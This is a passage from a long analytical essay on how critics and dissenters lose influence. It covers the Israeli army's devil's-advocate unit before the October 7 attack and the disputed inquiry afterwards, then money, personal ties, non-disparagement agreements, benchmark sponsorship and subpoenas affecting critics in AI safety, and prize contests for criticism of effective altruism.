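The head of the department described his efforts to warn in a letter of 3 December 2023, which Israel's Channel 12 reported without naming him. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises the letter. He wrote papers on 21 and 26 September that he said went to all the decision-makers in the army and the political leadership. On the 26th he also spoke at the intelligence branch's annual strategic assessment session, and the next day he made the same case at a weekly debate before the intelligence chief, Aharon Haliva.

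He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. If Hamas expected its position to get worse, it had a reason to act early. His argument was about motive, much like those in the department's Lebanon papers of the 1990s. The published parts of the letter mention no drills, weapons or captured plans.

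He does not seem to have foreseen an invasion. Hanauer and Connell cite an Israeli television report in which, according to a machine translation of the headline, he imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". Hamas did come to kidnap people, but it also overran army bases and held Israeli villages for hours. He was right that Hamas was about to act but apparently underestimated the scale. He may also have been only partly right about the reasons. Kuperwasser writes that Iran and Hezbollah already knew the outline of the operation in 2022, so the Saudi talks of 2023 may have affected its timing but cannot explain why Hamas planned it.

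The officer wrote his letter two months after the attack, when anyone in military intelligence had a reason to claim they had been right. Kuperwasser, writing more than a year after the attack, says it is not known whether the department dissented on Gaza at all, and that if it did, it influenced nobody. But the papers probably exist, because the officer gave exact dates and said they were widely read, so many people could have exposed him if he had made them up. Their wording is harder to judge from a summary, and a paper that clearly predicted an attack would deserve more credit than one that raised it as a possibility.

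Even the milder version should have prompted some action. Israeli newspapers later reported that the army had moved two commando companies from the Gaza border to the West Bank a few days before the attack. A credible warning of kidnapping raids would have been reason enough to keep them on the Gaza border.

### What people nearer the border knew

Other Israelis had evidence of preparations, which his argument lacked. Israeli intelligence had obtained two versions of Hamas's plan for a mass assault, one in 2018 and one in 2022. The later version was about 40 pages long, and the army code-named it Jericho Wall. It described drones knocking out cameras and communications before fighters attacked bases and kibbutzim on a sabbath or holiday. In July 2022 the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, the army formation guarding the border, briefed senior commanders on the plan and called such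 an invasion the gravest threat facing their forces. Other senior officers thought Hamas could not carry out the plan.

In 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, reported that Hamas was rehearsing the plan. The officer, whom Hanauer and Connell call Sergeant V, wrote in an email that the plan no longer existed only on paper. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." The young women who watched the border on camera reported men in civilian clothes studying maps and digging near the fence, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. Their superiors once told them that the men were farmers. A senior commander threatened one of the women with a court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

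On 12 September Hamas held a large exercise that it had previously held each December. A week later a document describing its attack plans circulated within the Gaza Division, according to the South China Morning Post's *Gaza war*, citing the broadcaster Kan. Lawfare adds that the plan was to take 200 to 250 hostages. Two days after the document circulated, the head of the Control Department sent out his first paper. He could reach every decision-maker in the country, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone shared the division's evidence with him.

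This gap existed partly because the department worked mostly from the research division's papers, and many of the border reports never reached that division. Uri Bar-Joseph, an intelligence historian at the University of Haifa, finds testimony that the Gaza Division's intelligence staff belittled the observers, and other testimony that their reports reached the Gaza Division but were lost on the way to higher ranks. Sergeant V sent her warnings to a small circle. Nobody wrote a "different opinion" memo before the attack. Kuperwasser thinks a formal dissent would have reached senior officers and obliged them to answer. It would at least have drawn a reply, though he may be too optimistic about what the reply would have been.

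Separating the two kinds of evidence also made each easier to dismiss. Officers who saw the drills could say that Hamas was posing, because the accepted view was that it did not want a war. Readers who were told that Hamas wanted a confrontation could assume it would only fire some rockets, since it was thought capable of little else.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a commander puts the chance of a major attack in the next month at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Suppose also that the drills are five times as likely if Hamas is about to attack as if it isn't, and the political developments three times as likely. The drills alone raise the chance to about 9%, and the politics alone to about 6%. If the two are independent, a commander who sees both should multiply the odds by fifteen, which gives a chance of about 23%. He might reasonably keep his troops on holiday leave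 at 6%, but that would be hard to justify at 23%.

### Why nobody acted

Hanauer and Connell consider the department's staff too small to test assessments of the many threats Israel faced, but they doubt that any amount of resources would have let it convince leaders who did not want to be persuaded. They may underrate the value of staff in one respect, because a larger department could have searched for evidence as well as making arguments, as Kashi did over Hezbollah's anti-ship missiles. But Kuperwasser counts at least five bodies with some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza, all with better resources than the department, and all of them misjudged Hamas.

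The second explanation is that readers discounted the officer's warnings because his job was to disagree. This fits Kuperwasser's account of the department's decline, as well as the experiments in which people discounted an assigned dissenter even when they knew he believed his own argument. The officer's letter suggests that he believed his. He also made the case four times in a week, which was unusual, but a busy general may not have distinguished this from routine dissent.

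However, the army also ignored people who had not been assigned to disagree. Sergeant V, the camera observers and the mid-ranking analysts who briefed Southern Command in early September all reported what they had seen or concluded in their ordinary work. The command's top intelligence officer told the analysts, "It's not going to happen." A credible human source in Gaza warned the Shin Bet of an attack around the end of September, and managers set that report aside too. The department's reputation may have reduced its influence, but an authentic dissenter would probably have had little more influence.

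Ten days before the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, his defence minister, the head of the Shin Bet, the national security adviser and Halevi agreed that Hamas did not want an escalation. The head of the department was addressing Haliva at about the same time. Stein (2024) argues that psychology and organisational weakness, the usual explanations of surprise, need to be considered alongside leaders' worldviews and the political priorities that follow from them. Bar-Joseph says one such priority was keeping Hamas in power in Gaza as a counterweight to the Palestinian Authority, which Netanyahu wanted so that he could avoid negotiations over a Palestinian state. A warning that Hamas was about to attack therefore implied that a central government policy had failed.

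Leaders also expected to be warned of an attack even if their assessment of Hamas was wrong. According to Bar-Joseph, they relied on a secret collection method that Israeli journalists call "the secret tool" and on Israeli SIM cards that the Shin Bet had planted with Hamas. Activation of the cards was supposed to signal a ground attack. Eli Zeira had relied on special listening devices in much the same way in 1973. A critic who questions an assessment gets little attention if his readers expect timely warning of any attack. Hamas did activate dozens of the cards in the early hours of 7 October, but the officers who discussed this by telephone did not conclude that an invasion was coming.

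These leaders did not reject every warning. Shmuel Bar, in an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), credits military intelligence and the Shin Bet with two documents each that gave strategic warning of war in 2023. Military intelligence told Netanyahu that Israel's internal conflict over his plan to weaken the courts was encouraging its enemies. Kuperwasser notes that these warnings concerned Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank, and did not include Gaza as a front from which an attack might come. On Kuperwasser's evidence, Bar is too generous in counting them as warnings of the October 7 attack. But they do show that the agencies could tell the prime minister things he did not want to hear. The agencies were wrong about Hamas largely because they believed their own assessment.

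About two weeks before the attack, Major General Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, had doubts about military intelligence's assessment of Hamas in Gaza and asked for it to be re-examined. Re-examining assessments was the Control Department's job, and its first paper on the subject was days old or about to appear. Kuperwasser says the task went instead to the head of the Palestinian section in the research division, who found no reason to change the assessment.

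This was capture, even if nobody intended it. The section head was a natural person to ask because he knew more about Hamas than anyone in the department, but he was being asked whether his own section was wrong. Hanauer and Connell thought that the first known request by a senior officer for an alternative view of Gaza came on the morning of the attack, when Halevi ordered a sceptical review. Finkelman's request came earlier, when an answer could still have mattered. If the department had received it, Finkelman, the general responsible for the border, would have been waiting for its answer, and its staff would have had good reason to demand the division's reports. The department might still have failed to change his mind, but the misdirected request is the best evidence that the procedure mattered and that the outcome did not depend entirely on closed minds at the top.

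### The army investigates itself

The army released limited results of its own inquiries in February 2025. Bar-Joseph notes that it gave a summary of 26 February to journalists but not to the public. The investigators found that military intelligence had thought Hamas could be restrained and was neither interested in a broad war nor preparing for one. They also found that reliance on the secret tool had for years greatly reduced the weight given to other kinds of intelligence. These findings are credible because an army has little reason to invent its own failures. The inquiries' weakness is that, as Benson reports, they did not examine the political leadership's decisions.

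In a letter to Halevi on 6 January 2025, the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, complained that the army had set up a special office under the deputy chief of staff to control all contact with his auditors. He said the office's practices departed from decades of custom and seriously harmed the audits, though he acknowledged that some material had arrived on time. This is one side's account, and an army at war has a fair reason to coordinate its replies. But an office that decides what auditors see can influence their findings.

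Bar-Joseph concludes that the mechanisms for control and doubt within intelligence research failed in 2023, as they had in 1973. That conclusion needs qualifying for the Control Department, because its head did produce a challenge and deliver it to the people who needed it. They neglected it, and making the department larger will not by itself fix that problem.

Kuperwasser wants military intelligence to rethink how it forms its assessments and how it chooses, trains and checks its research teams. Hanauer and Connell recommend structured analytic techniques, though the RAND pilot study they cite is weak support. Their best suggestion is more specific, a war game based on Hamas's plan. Israel had the plan for more than a year and could have had one side try to carry it out against the forces actually on the border. Officers who called the plan imaginary would then have had to say which step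 Hamas could not perform.

An independent body outside military intelligence would address a different weakness. If Finkelman had been able to take his question directly to such a body, the research division could not have kept the question from it. But the body would also have needed a right to see the border reports, and the agencies would probably resist such a body as they resisted the intelligence adviser.

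### Who appoints the commission of inquiry

The Israeli government appointed the Agranat Commission within weeks of the 1973 war. More than three years after October 7, Israel still has no equivalent, chiefly because politicians cannot agree on who should choose its members. Under existing law, the government decides whether to create a state commission of inquiry, and the chief justice appoints its members. The commission can summon witnesses and recommend action against named officials, although the government need not comply. In 2024, the most recent commission held Netanyahu personally responsible for a stampede at Mount Meron that killed 45 people.

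Netanyahu says that a state commission would be politically biased. His coalition proposed a panel of six instead, ideally approved by 80 of the 120 members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. If the members could not agree, the coalition and the opposition would appoint three each. An early version of the bill let the government define the scope of the investigation, according to i24NEWS's *Preliminary vote*. A later version passed its first reading in July 2026 by 59 votes to none, with the opposition boycotting.

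The later bill allowed the panel to work with only three of its six members. Ynet's *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts* explains that it could therefore operate without anyone the opposition had chosen. Such a rule can be defended, since otherwise either side could stop the inquiry by refusing to appoint anybody. But the opposition had already said it would not take part. The coalition's three appointees would therefore have investigated the coalition's own government, which would have made capture very likely.

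The objection to the chief justice, Yitzhak Amit, is weaker but has some merit. Intelligence officers had warned that the fight over the courts was inviting an attack, so a thorough commission would have to examine that fight, in which the Supreme Court was a party. Some bereaved families also distrust him. President Isaac Herzog suggested, as a compromise, that the court's deputy president, Noam Sohlberg, whom the right finds more acceptable, help settle the commission's membership (Ynet, *Nearly three years after October 7, inquiry delayed*). This would keep the choice away from the politicians under investigation without leaving it to Amit alone.

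Netanyahu lost his majority in the election of 27 October 2026 and stayed on as caretaker. On 25 November the Knesset voted 65 to 50 in a preliminary reading for a bill to create a five-member state commission. The bill came from the party of Gadi Eisenkot, who was trying to form a government. The commission would examine events from the end of the 2014 Gaza war to January 2026 and publish an interim report within a year. Eisenkot was chief of staff from 2015 to 2019, so the commission would examine his record as well as Netanyahu's. Including his record makes the terms of reference more credible, but it is also a good reason for him not to choose the members.

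Such a commission could obtain the two September papers, ask their recipients whether they had read them, and find out who gave Finkelman's question to the Palestinian section. But after the November vote, the bill still needed committee approval and three more readings. Karmel reported in *Knesset advances bills to form Oct. 7 state commission of inquiry* that Eisenkot's mandate to form a government would run out at the end of December and could then pass to Netanyahu.

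## 2017–2026: money and personal ties among critics in AI safety

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The field is small, and many of its experts have worked for the AI companies or live on grants from the same few donors. A critic in AI safety can depend on the people he criticises even though nobody appointed him, whereas Israeli politicians fought over who had the formal power to appoint a commission.

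Depending on donors for money can weaken criticism even if nobody orders critics to hold back. Donors who pay for research posts tend to prefer applicants who share their worries, so people who find those worries far-fetched may never enter the field. Showing this would require comparing the opinions of successful and unsuccessful applicants with similar qualifications. Donors also choose which questions to fund. If they were biased against a subject, there would be competent proposals on it that nobody would fund.

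Researchers may withhold criticism because they expect it to get them into trouble. It is hard to tell whether a silent person is afraid or has nothing to say, so the best evidence comes from comparisons, such as between an anonymous survey and signed statements, or between what people say before and after they leave a job. Critics may also lose access to models, meetings or colleagues. Companies and donors drop people for many reasons, so a lost invitation is weak evidence of retaliation unless uncritical people in the same position kept theirs.

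### Where the money comes from

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been the main donor to AI safety. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, set it up to give away their fortune. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants on potential risks from AI up to 1 December 2021. It put the founding grant for one research centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, at $55 million. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, repeats an estimate that Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023, which probably made it the largest funder of such work in the world.

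Nobody seems to have published a reliable current figure for Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding. The figure would depend heavily on whether it included the safety research that AI companies fund themselves. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, many of which are unrelated to AI. It also more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation.

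Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, is a clearer example of this concentration. It publishes every donation of $70,000 or more. Open Philanthropy, under its old or new name, has given $47.8 million of the roughly $50.1 million in donations with stated amounts since 2022, or about 95%. These figures exclude one grant of unstated size and all of Epoch's paid work, but Epoch would still find it hard to replace such a donor.

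When a field relies on one donor, work that the donor can't support may go unfunded. In the appeal *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that Good Ventures was not well placed to support some areas and organisations. For part of 2022, the FTX Future Fund, funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, looked like a large second source of money. The fund collapsed when the exchange went bankrupt that November, which presumably left its grantees more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

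Staff at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, may soon have more to give than any of these donors. Its seven cofounders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which Forbes put at about $3.7 billion each, according to Fortune (2026). Their pledges total about $21 billion, roughly a hundred times what Open Philanthropy had granted for AI risks by the end of 2021. Forbes assumed a company valuation of $183 billion, but in February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the company then let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of their shares. The company itself has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, and barred it from spending the money on elections (Anthropic, 2026).

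Much of the founders' money may go to other causes. But a nonprofit that hopes for some of it has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic, because damaging criticism could reduce the value of the shares that would pay for the gift. The incentive weakens once the donor has sold the shares. An outsider could look for bias by checking whether groups with Anthropic donors criticise Anthropic and its rivals equally often for similar conduct. Nobody appears to have done this.

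### A donor joins OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. As part of the deal Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would buy. It expected OpenAI to become important, and wanted to be close enough to influence what happened if it did.

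Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic. OpenAI's staff reviewed the announcement before Open Philanthropy published it.

None of this shows that the grant was a mistake. Open Philanthropy first consulted several other organisations, including safety groups and AI laboratories, and a board member can often influence a company more than an outside writer can. However, Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI and its rival DeepMind the most promising partners largely on the advice of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. It did not say whether those two had contributed to that advice.

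The grant also gave researchers who had no part in it a reason not to criticize OpenAI. Open Philanthropy was already funding research at other places, including the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. A researcher there who called OpenAI's strategy dangerous would have implied that his funder had misjudged the largest grant it had recommended in the field. No evidence has emerged that anyone kept quiet for this reason. One could look for it by asking those researchers what they thought in 2017 and comparing their answers with what they published.

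Such overlaps were not unusual. Amodei had earlier served on the panel reviewing applications for an AI safety grant competition run by another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, while advising Open Philanthropy, which contributed to the prize money. A young field naturally gives its few experts several roles, but as a result the same people's judgement affects both who enters the field and which laboratory looks trustworthy.

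Since August 2017 Open Philanthropy has generally not published relationships of this kind, and it has removed most of its older disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason, and says that the people who approve grants still consider relationships before doing so. Privacy is a fair reason, but readers who learn about the ties behind the OpenAI grant now have no way to tell whether those ties were typical.

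### The reception of "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. In their paper, they argued that research on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent collapse, relied too heavily on a "techno-utopian" approach, which treats advanced technology as essential to humanity's potential. They argued that this approach was only one of many and might increase the danger.

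Cremer described what happened next in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. EA is effective altruism, the movement to which many of the field's donors and researchers belong. She and Kemp wrote 28 versions of the paper and had more than twenty people review it, about half of them chosen because the pair expected them to be sceptical. She wrote that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors because of the paper. Some people, often senior scholars, tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. Others thanked the pair privately but said they would not have dared to write it.

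Several funders replied in the discussion. One wrote that such criticism would not count as "a black mark" in any decision he made. Another wrote that whoever had told Cremer and Kemp that funders would be upset "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to pay for detailed critical work on the movement's ideas, and the head of EA Funds said it was interested in doing the same.

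These replies do not contradict Cremer's account, because she had written that she did not know whether the scholars' fears were justified. She later added that her own dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested they were not. She was worried because people lower down the funding hierarchy acted on the fear anyway. Junior researchers need references and introductions from those people, and a donor's tolerance does not help them if they never hear about it. Her account is fairly good evidence of self-censorship but no evidence of retaliation. She withheld the scholars' names to protect them, so nobody else can check what they said.

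Other readers replied that the paper had met resistance because it was weak. One complained that it covered too many subjects and often asserted its criticisms without arguing for them. He was especially annoyed that it dismissed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, without giving the case for it. He thought a donor was entitled to stop paying for consistently bad arguments, but he acknowledged that people inside a way of thinking struggle to tell good criticism of it from bad.

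Another commenter compared donors in this field to a Christian foundation, which is surely entitled to favour applicants who believe in the Bible. That preference makes sense if the foundation wants to spread Christianity, but hiring only believers is a poor way to find out whether the Bible is accurate, and AI safety donors usually say that they want to find things out. The paper may well have been overambitious, but reviewers who thought so could have said it without mentioning funders, as many apparently did.

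### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars. Willison (2024) reproduced Piper's main findings.

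Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Gizmodo reported that some of the documents carried his signature and that some employees had been given only a week to decide. He may have signed without reading closely. OpenAI then began releasing most former employees from the agreements.

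The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. Former employees are among the few people who know how an AI company makes decisions but no longer report to its managers. By making them stay silent to keep money they had already earned, OpenAI controlled evidence that any outside critic would have needed, which was capture even though no review was under way.

It also made silence nearly worthless as evidence in OpenAI's favour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's safety plan is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that ten people leave. If they are free to talk, each has a 5% chance of criticising a sound plan in public and a 40% chance of criticising an unsound one. When all ten say nothing, the probability that the plan is sound is

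0.95¹⁰ / (0.95¹⁰ + 0.60¹⁰) ≈ 99%.

Now suppose that an agreement cuts those chances to 1% and 8%. The same silence gives

0.99¹⁰ / (0.99¹⁰ + 0.92¹⁰) ≈ 68%.

Real colleagues influence one another, so ten silences are weaker evidence than this in both cases. But an outsider who did not know about the agreement would have felt almost certain without good reason, and the agreement forbade anyone to disclose it.

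### FrontierMath and the effect of sponsors

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The next month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* described the arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the solutions to all but a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing for independent tests. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

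The contract did not bar Epoch from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch admitted that many of them did not know. According to a forum post cited by The Decoder, more than 60 contributors were unaware of OpenAI's role. Some might have refused to take part had they known. None of this shows that OpenAI misused the solutions or that o3's score was false. But OpenAI had an advantage that its competitors lacked, and it could decide when the public learned of that advantage.

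A benchmark is easier to check than a critique of a strategy, because someone can write new problems and run the test again. The best evidence on how sponsorship affects findings in general comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 out of 100 independent studies reported favourable effectiveness results, about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

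The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the real treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways the reviewers suggested sponsorship could bias a study, including how a sponsor frames the question and which results it reports. A reader who checked only the methods section would miss these.

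The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They attributed the difference between company-funded and other studies to bias, though companies may also fund products that are more likely to work, in which case some of the difference is real. The figures also don't transfer to AI strategy. A drug company sells the product it is testing. Most AI safety donors have no comparable product, although employees who donate shares in their own AI company come closer. But a sponsor's preferences could easily have a larger effect on an essay about AI strategy than on a drug trial, because the essay has far fewer constraints than a trial with a protocol and patients who recover or don't.

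### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

Critics who take no money from a company can still face legal pressure from it. In December 2024 Encode (2024), a small advocacy group, filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, supporting his attempt to stop the company from converting into a for-profit business. Encode was also campaigning for SB 53, a California bill that required large AI companies to be more open about safety and protected their whistleblowers. In 2025, while the legislature was still considering the bill, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI.

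Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who strongly criticises OpenAI's conduct, reproduced the nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. Several were about links with Musk or with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Another was for all of Encode's funding sources, and the seventh was for all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that the group, which had three full-time employees, had never spoken to Musk. Calvin refused to hand over his private communications.

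Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoena a routine step. He argued that Encode had inserted itself into a lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He said lawyers normally begin with broad requests and narrow them by negotiation. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill and, according to The Decoder, said the company's comments were meant to harmonise it with other standards.

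OpenAI had reason to ask who funded Encode, since the group had joined a rival's lawsuit. But it could have asked about Musk without requesting everything Encode had written about a bill that would regulate OpenAI. Its request to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had campaigned against the conversion, was also broader than necessary. It asked for all his documents about OpenAI's governance, which he said would have included a list of the journalists and former employees he had spoken to. Johnston said he had no part in the lawsuit. Kwon answered that the Midas Project had backed Musk's opposition to the conversion.

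In August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI, at least for the time being, from inquiring further into Musk's offer to buy the company and Meta's possible role in that offer (Koenig, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, 2025). Another ruling dismissed Musk's case in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026). Neither ruling establishes why OpenAI worded its requests as it did.

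Calvin and Johnston both kept criticising OpenAI after the subpoenas, though Calvin waited to tell the whole story until the governor had signed the bill, because he did not want to distract from it. The more important effect, if there was one, would be on groups that saw what happened and decided to write about something else. Those decisions would leave no trace, except perhaps in a confidential survey. Such groups may also hope for grants from OpenAI, and could then be asking for money from people who might demand their emails. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about $130 billion and shares all but one of its board members with the company, has made nonprofit leaders uneasy, partly because of the subpoenas.

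### What can be said for insiders

Critics with financial or personal ties to an AI company often know more about it than anyone else. An outsider who hasn't seen the company's systems may spend a year attacking a plan it dropped long ago, and its staff will notice the mistake. Open Philanthropy gave up some independence from OpenAI in exchange for weekly visits and a vote, and a sensible critic might do the same.

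Agreement among insiders can also have an innocent cause. If the evidence for some danger from AI is strong, people who study it will tend to become worried, then work for organisations that share the worry, and then make friends there. Their shared opinion would have come before the money. One way to tell the difference is to give the same evidence to competent people with no ties to the field and see whether they also become worried. Another is to check whether researchers' opinions change soon after they change donors. If so, the money probably had some influence.

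Donors have also paid for criticism of themselves. Open Philanthropy had given more than $14 million to the institute where Cremer worked, and after 2021 critics could also win prize money. But an offer to pay critics is only weak evidence of openness, because the donor usually decides which criticism is good enough to pay for.

Organisations that test AI models on the public's behalf have tried to limit these problems with rules about payment. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious reason to please a company, but METR still has another reason, because it can test an unreleased model only if the company gives it access.

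Epoch takes money from companies and relies on disclosure. It now promises to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish such arrangements without waiting to be asked. For every project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence, and it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. Its list of recent partners includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks so that it will have more money if AI becomes more important. These investments give it a small stake in the success of the industry it measures.

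These rules are better than the ones Epoch worked under in 2024, and the mathematicians would have benefited from them. But under them, Epoch still does not say how much any AI company has paid it, though it gives the exact dollar amounts of almost all its large donations.

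## 2022–2026: contests, war games and outside critiques of AI strategy

In 2022 and 2023, organisations that fund AI safety offered prizes for criticism to try to overcome their critics' reluctance. Researchers spent weeks having people who were worried about AI debate people who weren't, and designers built war games about the arrival of advanced AI. Other critics published objections that nobody had commissioned.

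### A contest for critics of effective altruism

In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) offered $100,000 for critical work on the theory or practice of effective altruism. Vaintrob worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, and the money came from the FTX Future Fund. Entrants could choose their own targets. Four of the original thirteen judges worked for the Centre or sat on its board, and another was Open Philanthropy's chief of staff. The organisers promised that judges would step aside if a conflict of interest interfered, and no judge could veto a winner.

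The contest drew 341 entries, of which 31 won prizes totaling $120,000. Jennifer Lin won one of the top prizes, $20,000, for a review of an influential report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated when transformative AI might arrive by comparing the computing power needed to train it with quantities from biology, such as the computation that evolution used to produce humans. Lin doubted that the AI designs of 2022 would scale up that far. She also argued that the comparison with evolution sets no upper limit on the computing power needed, because nobody knows how to specify a range of algorithms that includes transformative AI and that a computer could search efficiently. The judges liked the review but complained that it did not help readers who had to make decisions anyway. Decision-makers can reasonably want that help, but a critic can show that an estimate lacks support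 without having a better one.

Haydn Belfield won $5,000 for an essay on AI strategy. He used the examples of the physicist Leo Szilárd and the nuclear analyst Daniel Ellsberg to warn that well-meaning people can wrongly convince themselves they are in an arms race.

The clearest policy change concerned deworming, not AI. Joel McGuire and two colleagues won $1,000 for showing that GiveWell, which recommends charities, had underestimated how quickly the benefits of deworming children fade. GiveWell agreed that correcting this would lower its estimate, and said that correcting it earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. The organisers had also said they might pay $100,000 for work likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment" in the movement, but nobody won that prize.

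### Does a movement prefer large criticisms or small ones?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz submitted *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, which criticised the contest itself. The organisers had said they wanted to reward entries that changed their minds about something important, but then listed seven virtues they would look for, such as being constructive and focused. Mowshowitz asked why they did not just judge whether their minds had changed. He also noted that they defined "critical" mostly by reassuring entrants that they could end up agreeing with their target. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought the movement took for granted, and argued that it welcomed criticism of its tactics but not of these assumptions.

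The judges gave him $1,000, although many of them disagreed with his list. He later called the essay "largely a failed experiment" that had not changed minds. His complaint applies to much of what won, but one of the three top prizes went to a philosophical essay by Lukas Gloor that tried to rebuild the ethics of creating future people from its foundations. Michael Nielsen, another prizewinner, suggested a second panel of the movement's opponents. If both panels had scored the same entries, readers could have seen how much the choice of judges mattered.

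Scott Alexander had argued nearly the opposite in Astral Codex Ten's *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*. He thought sweeping criticism is comfortable because it accuses nobody in particular. Psychiatrists, he wrote, will cheerfully agree that their whole profession is racist, but get angry if someone asks why they prescribe one form of ketamine instead of a cheaper, similar one. His example of specific criticism in effective altruism was Nuño Sempere's review of $200 million in Open Philanthropy grants for criminal justice reform. Alexander could name people who would lose status if the review was right, and he could not have guessed its conclusion in advance, unlike that of an essay saying that people are more interconnected than they think.

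FTX went bankrupt a few weeks after the judges announced the winners. Money from its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had paid for the contest. An essay published under the name Sven Rone had argued that the movement depended on him and had not acknowledged the resulting conflicts of interest. It won nothing, though one judge later included it in a list of submissions worth highlighting. The essay did not allege fraud, and an essay contest was unlikely to uncover one. But the organisers had also cautioned entrants against criticising the actions or questioning the motives of a specific individual, especially without asking them first. This rule protects people from abuse, but it also discouraged the kind of criticism that Alexander thought hurts most.

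### Half a million dollars for changing a probability

The FTX Future Fund had meanwhile started a larger contest about AI. Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* listed the fund's own estimates and the changes to them that would win prizes. The fund estimated a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, would be developed by 2043. It also estimated a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of AGI and suffer an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070. Anyone whose analysis moved the second estimate down to 7% or up to 35% would get $500,000, and larger changes could earn up to $1.5 million.

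Few sponsors of a red team have said so precisely what would count as a successful challenge. Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence would need to be. Moving from 15% to 7% means dividing the odds by

(0.15 / 0.85) / (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 2.3,

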